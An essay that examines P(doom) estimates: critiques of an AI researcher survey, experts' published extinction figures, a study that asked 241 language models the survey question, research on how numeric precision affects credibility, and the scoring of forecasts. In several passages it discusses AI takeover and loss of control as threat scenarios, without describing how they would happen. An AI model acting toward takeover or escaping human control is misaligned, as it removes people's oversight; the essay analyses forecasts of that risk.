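Some researchers think the survey itself was flawed, apart from how journalists reported it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that many of them are written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction, and that some tell respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at everything. That assumption can't explain the 16.2 percent figure, because the general question doesn't include it. The "extremely bad" question does, and its mean was only 9 percent. Dietterich makes a stronger point when he says that few respondents were carrying out a careful risk analysis and that the survey did not ask them to justify their predictions.

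Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it. He complains that it invites speculation about extinction without saying how it would happen, what the AI could do or when. Variants of the question partly address this, since one specifies loss of control and another sets a limit of 100 years, but neither describes what the AI could do. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, points out that the team left out the main conferences on AI ethics. She also suspects that busy senior people ignore such invitations. Seniority made little difference to the answers, so missing senior people probably matters less than leaving out the ethics conferences.

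The article also raises the question of AI Impacts' funding, some of which has come from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited resources and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Grace replies in the FAQ that funding for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of it goes on paying respondents in order to reduce bias. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that funding distorts the results, but it doesn't address the milder complaint that people who worry about extinction are the most likely to run surveys about it.

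She thinks the question is worth asking because many people used to assume that nobody who works in AI was worried, and the survey showed they were wrong. She adds that governments rely on guesses about the future whether or not anyone writes them down. But she would treat the answers as rough estimates and usually respond with more dedicated analysis rather than act on the exact figures. Dietterich wants funding for similar analysis.

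O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, argue that asking experts for a probability hides the uncertainty and diversity of their views. In the summer of 2024 they put an open question to AI researchers instead: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 11 percent for malicious use, 10 percent for misuse and 9 percent for misinformation. (Another 4 percent concerned alignment and control, and some of those people may have had catastrophe in mind.)

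The 3 percent figure is meant as a corrective to the field's focus on extinction, and it works as one when read as a guide to researchers' priorities. It doesn't contradict the median of 5 percent, because a researcher can give extinction a 10 percent chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. A headline saying that only 3 percent of AI researchers worry about extinction would be as wrong as the coverage in Fox and The Independent. The sample behind the 3 percent is also weak, since the analysis used 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or about 4 percent, and respondents were offered no payment. The reported response rate of 7.6 percent matches the number of people who started the survey.

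### Five people who say 20 percent

Lists of well-known people's P(doom) figures are easier to remember than a survey. They reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, published a resignation post. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an online panic followed as millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), published the same day, listed several estimates: 99.99 percent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, around 20 percent from Elon Musk, 10 to 25 percent from Amodei, and 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award with Bengio. Axios explained that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction and others the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control, and quoted Hinton's view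 that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

PauseAI ranks P(doom) figures alongside the risks of one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, a year of weekly BASE jumps and a shark attack in a given year. The chance of dying at Russian roulette follows from the number of chambers, and accident records can supply the other two. A P(doom) has no comparable basis, but in the ranking it looks like the same kind of number. An earlier version, PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, warns that people define p(doom) differently and often give no time horizon.

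The differences are easiest to see among people who give the same number. At least four people besides Musk have said 20 percent. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes three of them, and AI Impacts lists the fourth, the philosopher Toby Ord, in a table of published estimates.

| Person | Year | What has a 20 percent chance | Deadline or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 2020 | Humanity fails to survive in charge of its future | If something more intelligent than us is created this century |
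| Yoshua Bengio | 2023 | It "turns out catastrophic" | None given |
| Paul Christiano, AI safety researcher | 2023 | Most humans die | Within 10 years of building AI that makes human labour obsolete |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | 2023 | She herself dies from AI | Before 2100 |

An interviewer had asked Krakovna about her own death. Her figure could be higher than her probability of extinction, since AI might kill her but spare most people, or lower, since she might die of something else first. Christiano also gave a 46 percent probability at the same time that humanity would have "irreversibly messed up our future" within the same ten years. Anyone listing his estimate has to choose between 20 and 46 percent. Ord has also given an unconditional estimate of 10 percent for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. His two figures are consistent if he thinks there is roughly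 an even chance that anyone will build such a system.

Other statements are hard to put in a list. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was asked in 2011 about extinction within a year of human-level AI and replied, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", adding that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. Emad Mostaque, the founder of Stability AI, gave 50 percent in 2024 for "an undefined time period". The keeper of a database of such estimates, commenting on *Existential risk from AI survey results*, concedes that most of them "aren't directly comparable".

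Even one person's figures can conflict. In 2024 Hinton gave his personal estimate of the risk as more than 50 percent, while Axios lists him at 10 to 20 percent. He may have changed his mind, or the lower figure may partly reflect the views of less worried colleagues. Adjusting for colleagues' views is sensible for someone who wants to be right, but it distorts an average of experts' estimates. Suppose two experts would say 10 and 50 percent on their own reasoning, for an average of 30. If the second hears the first's estimate and moves halfway towards it, to 30 percent, the average falls to 20 without any new evidence about AI, because the first expert's opinion now counts more heavily.

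### Whether to drop the term

Some of the strongest objections to P(doom) come from people who think the danger is very high. If Anyone Builds It calls a single probability "defeatist" because it doesn't distinguish a catastrophe that humanity can't prevent from one that it could prevent but won't. Suppose two people both put the risk at 50 percent. One thinks it is 50 percent whatever governments do. The other thinks it is 10 percent if governments halt the race to build superhuman AI and 90 percent if they don't, and considers a halt as likely as not. Only the second has a strong reason to campaign for a halt, but listeners can't tell this from the figure alone. If they assume that everyone who gives a high figure thinks like the first person, they may give up on preventing a disaster that was preventable.

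The website also complains that people in Silicon Valley trade the numbers "a bit like baseball cards" and forget that even a 5 percent chance of killing everyone would justify shutting the field down. Other critics in the AI safety community add that using the term has become a sign of group membership, and that two people can argue about their numbers for some time before they notice that they mean different events.

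*In partial defence of p(doom)* accepts much of this but still finds the question useful. Answers below 1 percent, around 20 percent and above 90 percent lead to very different conversations, and it takes only a few seconds to find out which one to have. Hearing a number also prompts people to ask why, and it shows those new to the arguments how seriously some researchers take the threat. The essay's author gives a P(doom) of about 80 percent, admits being poorly calibrated on such things, and doesn't think the term is worth spreading. The essay recommends that two people who know the subject talk about how the world might survive instead.

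The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because both want people to discuss the reasons behind the number. In a conversation, the listener can ask for those reasons, but readers of a published list can't, so the case for keeping the term in conversation only weakly supports publishing the lists.

### The same question put to 241 language models

Published estimates also reach people through chatbots, whose training data probably include the survey, the news reports and the lists. On 6 November 2026 Kauk gave the survey's general question, word for word, to language models from 33 developers. Each model had to give a probability, a 90 percent confidence range, the most likely of four listed causes, and a brief explanation. Kauk ran every query five times at each setting a model offered for how much to reason before answering, at a total cost of about $35.

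Across the 241 models in the analysis, the median answer was 10 percent and the mean was 10.2 percent. The standard deviation was 4.6 percentage points, a fifth of the researchers' 23. Averaging explains a little of this agreement, because each model's figure is usually the mean of five runs, whereas each researcher answered once. Judging by how much the runs varied, single answers from the models would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points, still a quarter of the researchers'.

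Estimates from newer models varied less than those from older ones but were not higher. The standard deviation was 5.5 points for models released before 5 March 2026 and 3.4 for those released from then on. Estimates rose with price, from 7 percent for a typical model at 3 cents per million input tokens (words or parts of words) to 13.2 percent for one at $16. Extra reasoning hardly changed the best guess, but the upper end of the range was 2.7 points higher at the maximum reasoning setting than at medium. Loss of control was the most likely cause in 88 percent of answers.

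The study cannot show whether newer models' answers reflect knowledge of their own abilities, a possibility Kauk raises. The answers may agree only because the models share more training data, including published estimates, or because developers train them in similar ways. Price is a rough indicator of ability, so the results are also consistent with more capable systems recognising a danger in themselves. The study used a single English prompt, and Kauk notes that a model's output is not a belief.

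A search for words such as "survey", "researchers" and "forecasters" found that 18 percent of explanations referred to surveys or experts. This doesn't measure how many models copied a published number, because a model could write that experts disagree without using their estimates, or repeat a survey result without mentioning the survey. The models' answer of 10 percent lies between the survey's median of 5 percent and mean of 16.2 percent for this question. Kauk thinks the answer plausibly reflects an average of what people have written, shaped by the training that developers use to align their models.

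Someone who asks five chatbots and gets roughly 10 percent from each could easily conclude that experts agree, even though the researchers' answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent. Kauk warns of this apparent consensus on AI risk "that does not exist among humans". It can also reinforce itself. A journalist may report the chatbots' answers, the article may enter the next models' training data, and a researcher may consult one of those models before filling in a survey. Each step adds another source for the number but no new evidence. The title of Kauk's own paper, which gives 10 percent without qualification, could start such a chain.

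Something similar could happen in surveys of people. The AI Impacts invitation links to earlier rounds, so participants can look up how colleagues answered last time, although Grace says the linked documents don't give extinction much prominence. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes was already 5 percent in the first round, in 2016, so reports of the series can't have created that figure, though they may have helped keep it there. Kauk proposes testing language models more directly, by withholding published estimates from the training data and checking whether the models still answer about 10 percent.

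## Whether a number makes a forecast more believable

Someone who reads "16.2 percent" in a headline or a chatbot's answer may assume that a careful calculation produced it, and so believe it more readily. A 2007 US National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq avoided precise numbers because they "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) uses the term "illusions of rigor" for the thesis that people treat quantified claims as better founded than they are.

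A forecast can be made more precise by using a number instead of a word such as "unlikely", an exact number instead of a round one (16.2 percent instead of 16), or a single number instead of a range. One kind of precision might persuade people while another puts them off, so each needs its own evidence. Most of that evidence comes from experiments on prices, deadlines, ball games and stock tips. None of these experiments was about AI, and some of the results apply to extinction forecasts much better than others.

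### Exact and round numbers

In 2014 Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer published two experiments on what people infer from extra digits. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes the first, in which volunteers saw answers that other people had supposedly given to geography questions. They judged someone who answered 20.85 miles to be more confident than someone who answered 21. In the second, 163 paid participants guessed prices with the help of suggestions from an audience, then chose which audience members would advise them in later rounds. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* reports that they preferred advisers who had suggested prices like $63 to those who had suggested prices like $60. Anyone can add digits, so an adviser who knows very little can also benefit from this preference.

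One explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker gives as much detail as she can support and no more. If a friend says a drive takes two hours, you allow for a wide margin, but if she says 115 minutes, you suppose she has timed it. Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, tested this by telling 90 students that a construction project would last "1 year", "12 months" or "52 weeks" and asking them to mark the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. The average gap between the two dates was 140 days for "1 year", 105 for "12 months" and 84 for "52 weeks".

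Forecasts in finer units seemed more precise to people only when they trusted the source, as we would expect if listeners are making an inference about the speaker. In one experiment, 128 people read that a car maker would release a new model in "2 years" or "104 weeks". When the news came from the company's chief research officer, people who read "104 weeks" expected any delay to last 9.6 months on average, compared with 17.6 months for "2 years". When it came from a rumour on a fan website, the unit made no significant difference. In another experiment, 65 people imagined a power cut that the electricity company promised to fix within "4 days" or "96 hours". For a company with a reputation for honesty, "96 hours" raised the estimated chance of a repair on the fourth day from 26 to 49 percent. For a company that had repeatedly falsified its financial reports, the wording had no significant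 effect.

Only about 16 people read each version of the power-cut story, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. But the experiments suggest that the decimal in 16.2 percent mostly affects readers who already think AI researchers know what they are talking about, and has little effect on those who regard the forecast as guesswork.

It may also matter whether a person chose the number. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, asked 112 people to estimate what shops pay for a DVD drive that sells for $29.75 or $30. When a retailer had stated the price, people guessed that the cost was $4.70 below the price if it was $29.75, but $8.20 below if it was $30. The difference between the two groups was 0.82 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a measure on which psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small and 0.8 large. When a computer had supposedly calculated the same price by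 averaging the prices at three shops, the effect almost disappeared, falling to 0.1.

The survey's 16.2 percent is also a calculated average. A reader who knows this might ignore the decimal, since nobody chose it to show how much they knew. But newspaper readers often don't know this, and they may draw conclusions from a journalist's choice to write "16.2 percent" instead of "about 16."

More digits do not always help. All 49 studies of exact prices in negotiation published by March 2016 found that they worked better than round ones, but nearly all the participants were amateurs. In *The too-much precision effect*, Loschelder, Friese and colleagues (2016) showed a house listing to 230 amateurs and to 223 German estate agents with an average of 17 years' experience. The asking price had between two and eight exact digits, ranging from €980,000 to figures such as €978,781.63. Everyone then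 gave the highest price they would pay. For the amateurs, the best-fitting line rises from about €602,000 for the round price to €779,000 for the most exact one. For the agents, a curve fits better, rising from €641,000 to about €724,000 at five digits and then falling to €616,000 at eight.

The agents' ratings of the seller's competence accounted statistically for the rise and fall, which suggests they thought a seller whose price included 63 cents didn't understand the business. The difference between the two groups' curves was only borderline significant in this experiment (p = 0.067), but the same pattern appeared across all five experiments, in which 1,320 people negotiated over houses, jewellery, cars and jobs.

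Schultze (2020), in *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking*, tested whether very precise advice carries a similar penalty to a very precise asking price. In this preregistered experiment, with its design and predictions fixed in advance, 195 people relied on advice more, or at least no less, as it became more precise, even at the highest level of precision. People who thought better of the advice also relied on it more, which fits the idea that they take precision as a sign of quality. Expertise may explain why the estate agents behaved differently, since people need some knowledge of a field to recognise that a number is too exact to be believed.

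An experienced forecaster is likely to see the last two digits of the forum writer's 17.42 percent P(doom) as a mistake, while a newcomer may see them as a sign of care. Explaining why a number is so exact can keep experts from penalizing it. The Association for Psychological Science's *$384,961.42 for a House?* describes an experiment with car salespeople in which the seller justified a very exact price by listing things like a small scratch and recent inspections. The salespeople were then willing to pay as much as they were when the price was only moderately exact. The survey's decimal comes from averaging 1,321 answers, so a report that mentions this should lose no credibility with expert readers.

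Believing a number is also different from acting on it. Wadhwa and Zhang, in *When Numbers Make You Feel*, told 100 people that a vaccine reduces the chance of catching bird flu by either 60.00 or 60.41 percent. On a nine-point scale, the average intention to get vaccinated was 4.92 for the round number and 3.80 for the precise one (d = 0.45), though the two groups considered the vaccine about equally effective. Round numbers also did better in five further experiments on flossing, diet and similar habits. Wadhwa and Zhang think round numbers are easier to take in, and so make people feel the danger more strongly.

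The round figure here was written as "60.00%", which is unusual for a round number, although people in a separate check did rate such figures as less precise. If the result carries over to AI, a campaigner who wants people to act would do better with "one in six" than with 16.2 percent, even if the decimal makes the claim look better researched.

### What "unlikely" means

The alternative to a number is usually a word, and people understand probability words very differently. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, asked 141 people which percentage best captures "unlikely". The average answer was 48 percent, with a standard deviation of 27 points. Earlier reviews had put it at about 20 percent. An average near 50 percent suggests that some people misunderstood the question, perhaps by reporting how unlikely the event was rather than how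 likely. "Likely" averaged 63 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

Official definitions of probability terms can differ from ordinary usage. Friedman and colleagues used a US intelligence scale that divides 0 to 100 percent into seven equal parts, from "remote" to "almost certain". The scale labels the survey's mean of 16.2 percent "very unlikely" and its median of 5 percent "remote". But a review of how people ordinarily use such terms, which Friedman and colleagues also cite, puts "unlikely" at 16 percent and "very unlikely" at 8. A newspaper could therefore accurately report the mean as "AI researchers consider catastrophe unlikely", which would alarm far fewer people than "AI researchers see a 16 percent chance of catastrophe".

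The two sentences can describe the same probability and still leave different impressions because they differ in directionality, which is whether an expression draws attention to an event happening or to its not happening. If a friend says there is "some chance" she will come to dinner, you might set a place for her. If she says it is "doubtful", you probably won't, though both phrases suggest a low probability. Words like "unlikely" and "doubtful" draw attention to the event not happening.

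Percentages usually draw attention to the chance that an event will happen, even when they are low. The phrase "a 16 percent chance of extinction" mentions extinction but leaves readers to work out the 84 percent chance of avoiding it. Readers' reactions also depend on what they expected. The figure will probably seem shockingly high to someone who thought of extinction as science fiction, but it may reassure someone who expected near-certain doom.

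### Credibility before and after the event

Collins and Mandel tested whether directionality affects a forecaster's credibility. In two experiments, with 258 and 601 people, participants imagined asking a financial adviser about a company's stock. The adviser said that a large rise was "unlikely" or "likely", or gave a probability of about 20% or 70% (25% or 75% in the second experiment). Participants imagined following the forecast, buying the stock only if the probability was high. They then learned whether the stock had risen or fallen, and rated how accurate the adviser was, how much credit or blame the adviser deserved, and how much they would trust the adviser in future. Collins and Mandel combined these ratings into one measure of credibility.

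| Forecast of a rise | What the stock did | More credible adviser | d, first experiment | d, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlikely", or 20–25% | Rose | The one who gave a number | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| "Unlikely", or 20–25% | Fell | The one who used the word | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| "Likely", or 70–75% | Rose or fell | No significant difference | – | – |

The results make more sense if people treat a forecast as advice than if they simply prefer numbers, because the adviser who gave a percentage did not do better in every row. "Unlikely" sounds like a recommendation not to buy, so the adviser gets the credit when the stock falls and the blame when it rises. "A 20 percent chance" is a less definite recommendation, so the adviser gets less credit and less blame. At high probabilities the word and the number both suggest buying, and the choice between them no longer matters.

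People gave all these ratings after learning the outcome. Collins and Mandel also cite experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, who asked about credibility beforehand and found no significant difference between forecasts in words and forecasts in numbers. Collins and Mandel doubt that people can judge a forecaster sensibly from a few lines of text before they know what happened, and readers of an extinction forecast are in that position. On this evidence, replacing "unlikely" with "16 percent" should not by itself make AI researchers more credible today.

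Giving a number might make forecasters less credible later. In the experiments, a low number protected the adviser's credibility when the event happened, but after an extinction nobody would be left to credit the forecaster for saying 16 percent instead of "unlikely". People could still judge the forecast after some kinds of disempowerment. As long as no catastrophe happens, the second row of the table applies, and the forecaster who said "unlikely" looks better than the one who gave a number. A researcher who cares mainly about reputation therefore has a reason to avoid percentages, even if they are useful to others.

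In November 2026 Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano had told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The phrase "high risk" doesn't specify a probability, and in ordinary use it combines how probable something is with how bad it would be. Doctors may describe an operation as high-risk if one patient in twenty dies, though few people would call a 5 percent chance of rain high. One listener could take Christiano to mean 15 percent and another 70, and both readings would fit the phrase. His 2023 estimates of 20 and 46 percent don't settle which is right, because they were for other events over a longer period.

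But the phrase clearly points towards a takeover and implies that someone should do something about it. If Christiano's probability were 30 percent, "a takeover is unlikely" would be just as accurate and would suggest the opposite response. Collins and Mandel found that, at low probabilities, people thought words conveyed a recommendation more clearly than a probability, while the reverse was true of numbers. They advise experts to use numbers for forecasts and to argue separately for what people should do. Here, that would mean giving the probability of a takeover by November 2029 as a percentage, then explaining why that risk is too high.

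### A single figure or a range

Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice…*, found that people were more likely to follow a forecast that came with a range, even though a range shows that the forecaster is unsure. Their 12 preregistered studies had 17,615 participants, who first made their own forecasts, mostly of scores in basketball, baseball or American football. Participants then saw a best guess from a statistical model or a human adviser, either alone ("45 total points") or with an interval ("a 75% chance" of between 30 and 60 points). In most of the studies, they then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the adviser's, and earned a bonus if it was accurate.

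In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more when it came with an interval, and in seven of those the difference was statistically significant. The effect was not large. Across the sports studies, the interval raised the share of choices that followed the adviser by about three percentage points, for example from 30.4 to 33.1 percent in the biggest study, with 3,842 people. In July 2020, 3,622 people forecast the number of US COVID-19 deaths by 1 August. After seeing a model's forecast, they moved 48 percent of the way towards it if it had no interval and 52 percent if it had one.

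In a study of 1,959 people who estimated what other survey participants preferred, such as politics or sport, adding an interval to an adviser's answer made people about six percentage points more likely to choose it. They chose it 34.8 percent of the time without an interval, 40.6 percent with a 75 percent interval, and 40.8 percent with a wider 95 percent interval. The width made no real difference, so people may be responding to the fact that the adviser has thought about uncertainty at all. In a baseball study with 1,205 people, an interval had about the same effect whether the advice was good or random.

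Most of the effect came from people whose own guess lay outside the interval, who could see from it that they were probably wrong. Among those whose guess lay inside, the results were mixed, and in the COVID-19 study the interval made them rely on the model less. An honest range for AI risk is so wide that almost any reader's own estimate falls inside it. The middle 90 percent of the researchers' answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. Printing that range next to the mean would show how much the researchers disagree, but it would give few readers a reason to change their minds.

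The 95 percent confidence interval for the survey's mean, 15 to 17.4 percent, is the range that would probably persuade more people, but it is misleading. Most readers' guesses would fall outside it, and they might conclude that experts have narrowed down the risk of extinction, when the interval describes only the average opinion. Gaertig and Simmons studied intervals around quantities that have a true value, such as points and deaths, and people may treat a range around a probability differently.

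However, people don't welcome every range. Zhang and Schwarz describe an older experiment in which the true value of a quantity was $22.5 billion. Eighty percent of participants preferred an estimate of $18–20 billion to one of $20–40 billion, although only the second contained the right answer. They seem to have wanted a close, informative estimate, even if it was wrong. Many readers may find Carlsmith's range of 1 to 40 percent no more useful than the $20–40 billion estimate.

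*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) helps to explain these results. In 11 studies with 4,806 people, participants thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure" than of confident ones. But they did not dislike advisers who expressed uncertainty through a range, a numerical probability or the statement that one outcome was "more likely" than another. A percentage may therefore let an expert admit uncertainty without seeming ignorant. Hinton and Legg gave up that advantage when Hinton called such estimates a wild guess and Legg said nobody had a good one. These experiments suggest their caution was less persuasive than a bare number, though it was probably more accurate.

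### Numbers and risky decisions

Friedman and colleagues tested the "illusions of rigor" thesis on professional decision makers. They recruited 407 national security officials, mostly US lieutenant colonels, colonels and their naval equivalents, along with 3,017 people online. In the first of two preregistered experiments, participants read about a proposed hostage rescue, a drone strike or a plan to help local forces fight an insurgency. Half saw every probability in words and half saw percentages.

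In one version of the rescue story, ISIS was holding three aid workers in Syria. It was "likely", or 65 percent probable, that they were in a particular compound. If they were there, it was "very likely", or 80 percent probable, that special forces could bring them out alive. There was also an even chance that American soldiers would be hurt. Participants used seven-point scales to rate their support for the mission and their support for waiting for more information.

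Friedman and colleagues found that numbers did not make people more willing to act or less interested in further information, as would be expected if numbers create an illusion of rigor. Numbers also did not strengthen people's existing reactions by making good plans look better and bad plans look worse.

| Group | Effect of numbers on support for acting | Effect on support for waiting |
|---|---|---|
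| 1,458 online participants | Fell by 0.45 points (p < 0.001) | Rose |
| 208 officials, all three stories | Fell by 0.10 points (p = 0.49) | Rose |
| 199 other officials, rescue story only | Fell from 5.33 to 4.52 | Rose from 3.14 to 4.11 |

The evidence is weaker for the 208 officials than for the other two groups, because a fall of 0.10 points could easily be due to chance. But numbers made none of the groups more willing to act. The largest fall came in stories with middling odds, not in those where the plan looked bad. People who saw numbers were slightly, but not significantly, more confident in their ability to judge the uncertainty, so it is unlikely that the percentages had simply confused them.

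Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers made people more cautious. One possible reason is that people can multiply 65 percent by 80 percent and find that the rescue has only a 52 percent chance of success, whereas "likely" and "very likely" can't be multiplied and together sound like good odds. "Likely" may also encourage people to think about success, while 65 percent makes it easier to notice the 35 percent chance that the hostages are somewhere else.

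This is good evidence against the worry that people given a P(doom) number will stop asking questions and rush into a decision. It is weaker evidence about whether they find the number credible, because Friedman and colleagues measured support for acting and for waiting. An official might consider 65 percent a rigorous estimate and reject the mission for that reason. Participants were also told, in both versions of the story, that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. Headlines about extinction rarely include such a warning, and the illusion might be stronger without one.

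It is also unclear which decision about AI corresponds to the rescue mission. If the risky action is building more powerful systems, the result suggests that a percentage would make people more hesitant to build them. If it is passing an expensive law that restricts AI companies, the same caution would make people want to wait for better evidence. The stories about hostages and drone strikes cannot show which action people would have in mind when they read that there is a 16 percent chance of extinction.

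An experiment on AI risk itself could settle much of this. Researchers would give randomly assigned groups the same short account of the survey, varying only whether the result appears as "16.2 percent", "about one in six", "unlikely" or "a serious risk", and whether the spread of answers is included. Readers would then answer separate questions about how well founded the claim seems, how probable they now think a catastrophe is, and which policies they support. Existing studies mostly measure one of these, so the others have to be inferred.

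### People who produce the numbers

Numbers had a worse effect on the people making the estimates. In the second experiment, the 208 officials and another 1,561 people online answered 35 questions on foreign affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014 or whether the Syrian president would be killed or leave the country within six months. Half answered with percentages and half with the seven terms of the intelligence scale. Friedman and colleagues converted every answer to one of seven values so that the finer scale of the percentages would not affect the comparison.

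Officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14 percent worse than those who used words, and for online participants the difference was 11 percent. The reason was overconfidence, as people who used numbers more often chose values near 0 or 100 and were too often wrong. The officials' answers were on average 26 percentage points away from 50 percent when they used numbers and 19 points away when they used words. For the online participants, the figures were 29 and 22 points.

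Part of this difference may come from how people use the words. Someone might use "remote" only for events with a chance of about 1 percent, although on the scale it covers anything up to 14 percent. When Friedman and colleagues allowed for this by assigning other values to the terms, the gap shrank to between 4 and 8 percent but remained statistically significant. Most of the gap came from the least accurate people. Among the more accurate half of each group, those who used numbers did about as well as those who used words. Friedman and colleagues think training would help, since other research has found that an hour of it can markedly reduce overconfidence.

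If the AI researchers responded to the percentage format as these officials did, some of their answers near zero and some at 70 percent or more are more extreme than what they believe. The exaggerated high answers would raise the 16.2 percent mean by more than the exaggerated low answers would lower it.

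## Whether such forecasts can be tested

Friedman and colleagues used questions with known answers, so they could tell that officials became overconfident when using numbers. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way, because nobody would survive to score it. Anyone deciding whether to trust the survey's 16.2 percent or the superforecasters' 0.38 percent has to look at how forecasters did on other questions, or at events that should come before a catastrophe.

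### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast once the outcome is known. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute reports, superforecasters had given that outcome a probability of 2.3 percent and experts 8.6 percent. The Brier score, familiar from the comparison of pooling rules, and the logarithmic score would grade these forecasts as follows, where p is the forecast and the outcome is 1 or 0:

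Brier score = (p − outcome)²

logarithmic score = −ln(probability given to what actually happened)

| | Superforecasters (2.3%) | Experts (8.6%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.955 | 0.835 |
| Brier score if AI had not reached gold level | 0.0005 | 0.007 |
| Logarithmic score | 3.77 | 2.45 |
| Logarithmic score if AI had not reached gold level | 0.02 | 0.09 |

Lower is better under both rules. Both groups did badly, since someone who simply answered 50 percent would have scored 0.25 and 0.69.

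The rules differ most for very small probabilities. If the superforecasters had said one in a million, their Brier score would have risen only from 0.955 to 1, but their logarithmic score would have risen from 3.77 to 13.8. Someone who had said zero would have received an infinite penalty, which no later success could offset. Any AI researcher who answered exactly zero to the extinction question risks the same penalty.

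Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters can expect the best score by stating what they really believe. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If you believe the probability is q but state p, the score you should expect is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

You can't change the second part, and the first is zero only if p equals q.

A single score is weak evidence about calibration, because events that a good forecaster puts at 2.3 percent should still happen about once in 43 times. If she gives a 20 percent chance to each of 25 unrelated events, she should expect five to happen, but anything from one to nine would be unsurprising. With 400 such events the plausible range is 64 to 96, or 16 to 24 percent, which makes the test fairly precise.

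Forecasts of small probabilities take a longer record to test. If a forecaster correctly gives each of 100 events a 1 percent chance, there is still a 37 percent chance that none of them happens. That chance falls below 5 percent only after about 300 events. Forecasters of advanced AI have nowhere near that many resolved forecasts, and Sarma and colleagues list this lack among the field's main weaknesses.

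### What ten quiet years would show

Humanity's survival is itself evidence about the risk, but it is very weak evidence. Suppose one person gives AI catastrophe a 16 percent chance over the next century, another gives it 0.38 percent, and both spread the risk evenly over the years. (The survey's own question had no deadline and included disempowerment, so this is a simplification.) The chance of catastrophe in the first ten years is then 1.6 percent for one and 0.038 percent for the other. If nothing happens, the evidence favours the lower figure by a factor of

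0.99962 / 0.984 ≈ 1.02

A reader who initially found the two figures equally plausible should now assign a 50.4 percent probability to the lower one being correct. A whole century of survival would favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.19, raising that probability to 54 percent. It would take about 18 such centuries to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1.

Forecasts with short deadlines are easier to test. If Christiano's "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years means 30 percent, then three years without a takeover would still be only 1.4 times as likely under a forecast of 1 percent as under his. This comparison also assumes that the warning had no effect. Someone who expected a disaster unless governments acted could reasonably attribute its absence to whatever governments did in that time.

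### A forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

Forecasters could instead earn trust by forecasting other questions well. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that this fails for rare events. In their thought experiment, forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event, and those probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that she says 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower than that.

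F is the better forecaster by construction. But Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that each forecaster would have to make on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule, or a trillion under the Brier rule, for F to have a 95 percent chance of the better average score. They conclude that a habit of overestimating rare events is "empirically undetectable".

The numbers are so large because G's mistake costs her so little. Call her floor ε, which here is 0.01. By the formula for the expected Brier score, she loses (ε − p)² on an event with a true probability p below ε, and nothing on any other event. Averaged over all events, her loss is

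∫₀^ε (ε − p)² dp = ε³/3 ≈ 0.0000003

Under the logarithmic rule it is about ε²/4, or 0.000025. Meanwhile luck moves each individual score up or down, with a variance that Narayanan and Kapoor put at about 0.1. The number of forecasts needed grows with the variance divided by the square of the loss, so it is proportional to 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score and 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score. With ε at 0.01 these are a trillion and a hundred million. (They leave out the constant factors. With those included, the figures become about two trillion and two billion.)

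However, the calculation assumes that F and G forecast different sets of events, so most of the variance comes from which events each happens to get and how those turn out. If they answer the same questions, this luck affects both equally, and it cancels completely on the 99 out of 100 questions where their forecasts are identical.

Only events with a true probability below 1 percent can separate them. When such an event doesn't happen, F gains a tiny amount, ε² − p². When it does happen, F loses about 2(ε − p), because G's forecast was higher. The variance of the difference between their Brier scores, per question, is therefore about

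∫₀^ε p × 4(ε − p)² dp = ε⁴/3

For a 95 percent chance of finishing ahead, F's expected lead has to be 1.645 standard errors, which requires

N = 1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² ≈ 8.1/ε² = 81,000 questions

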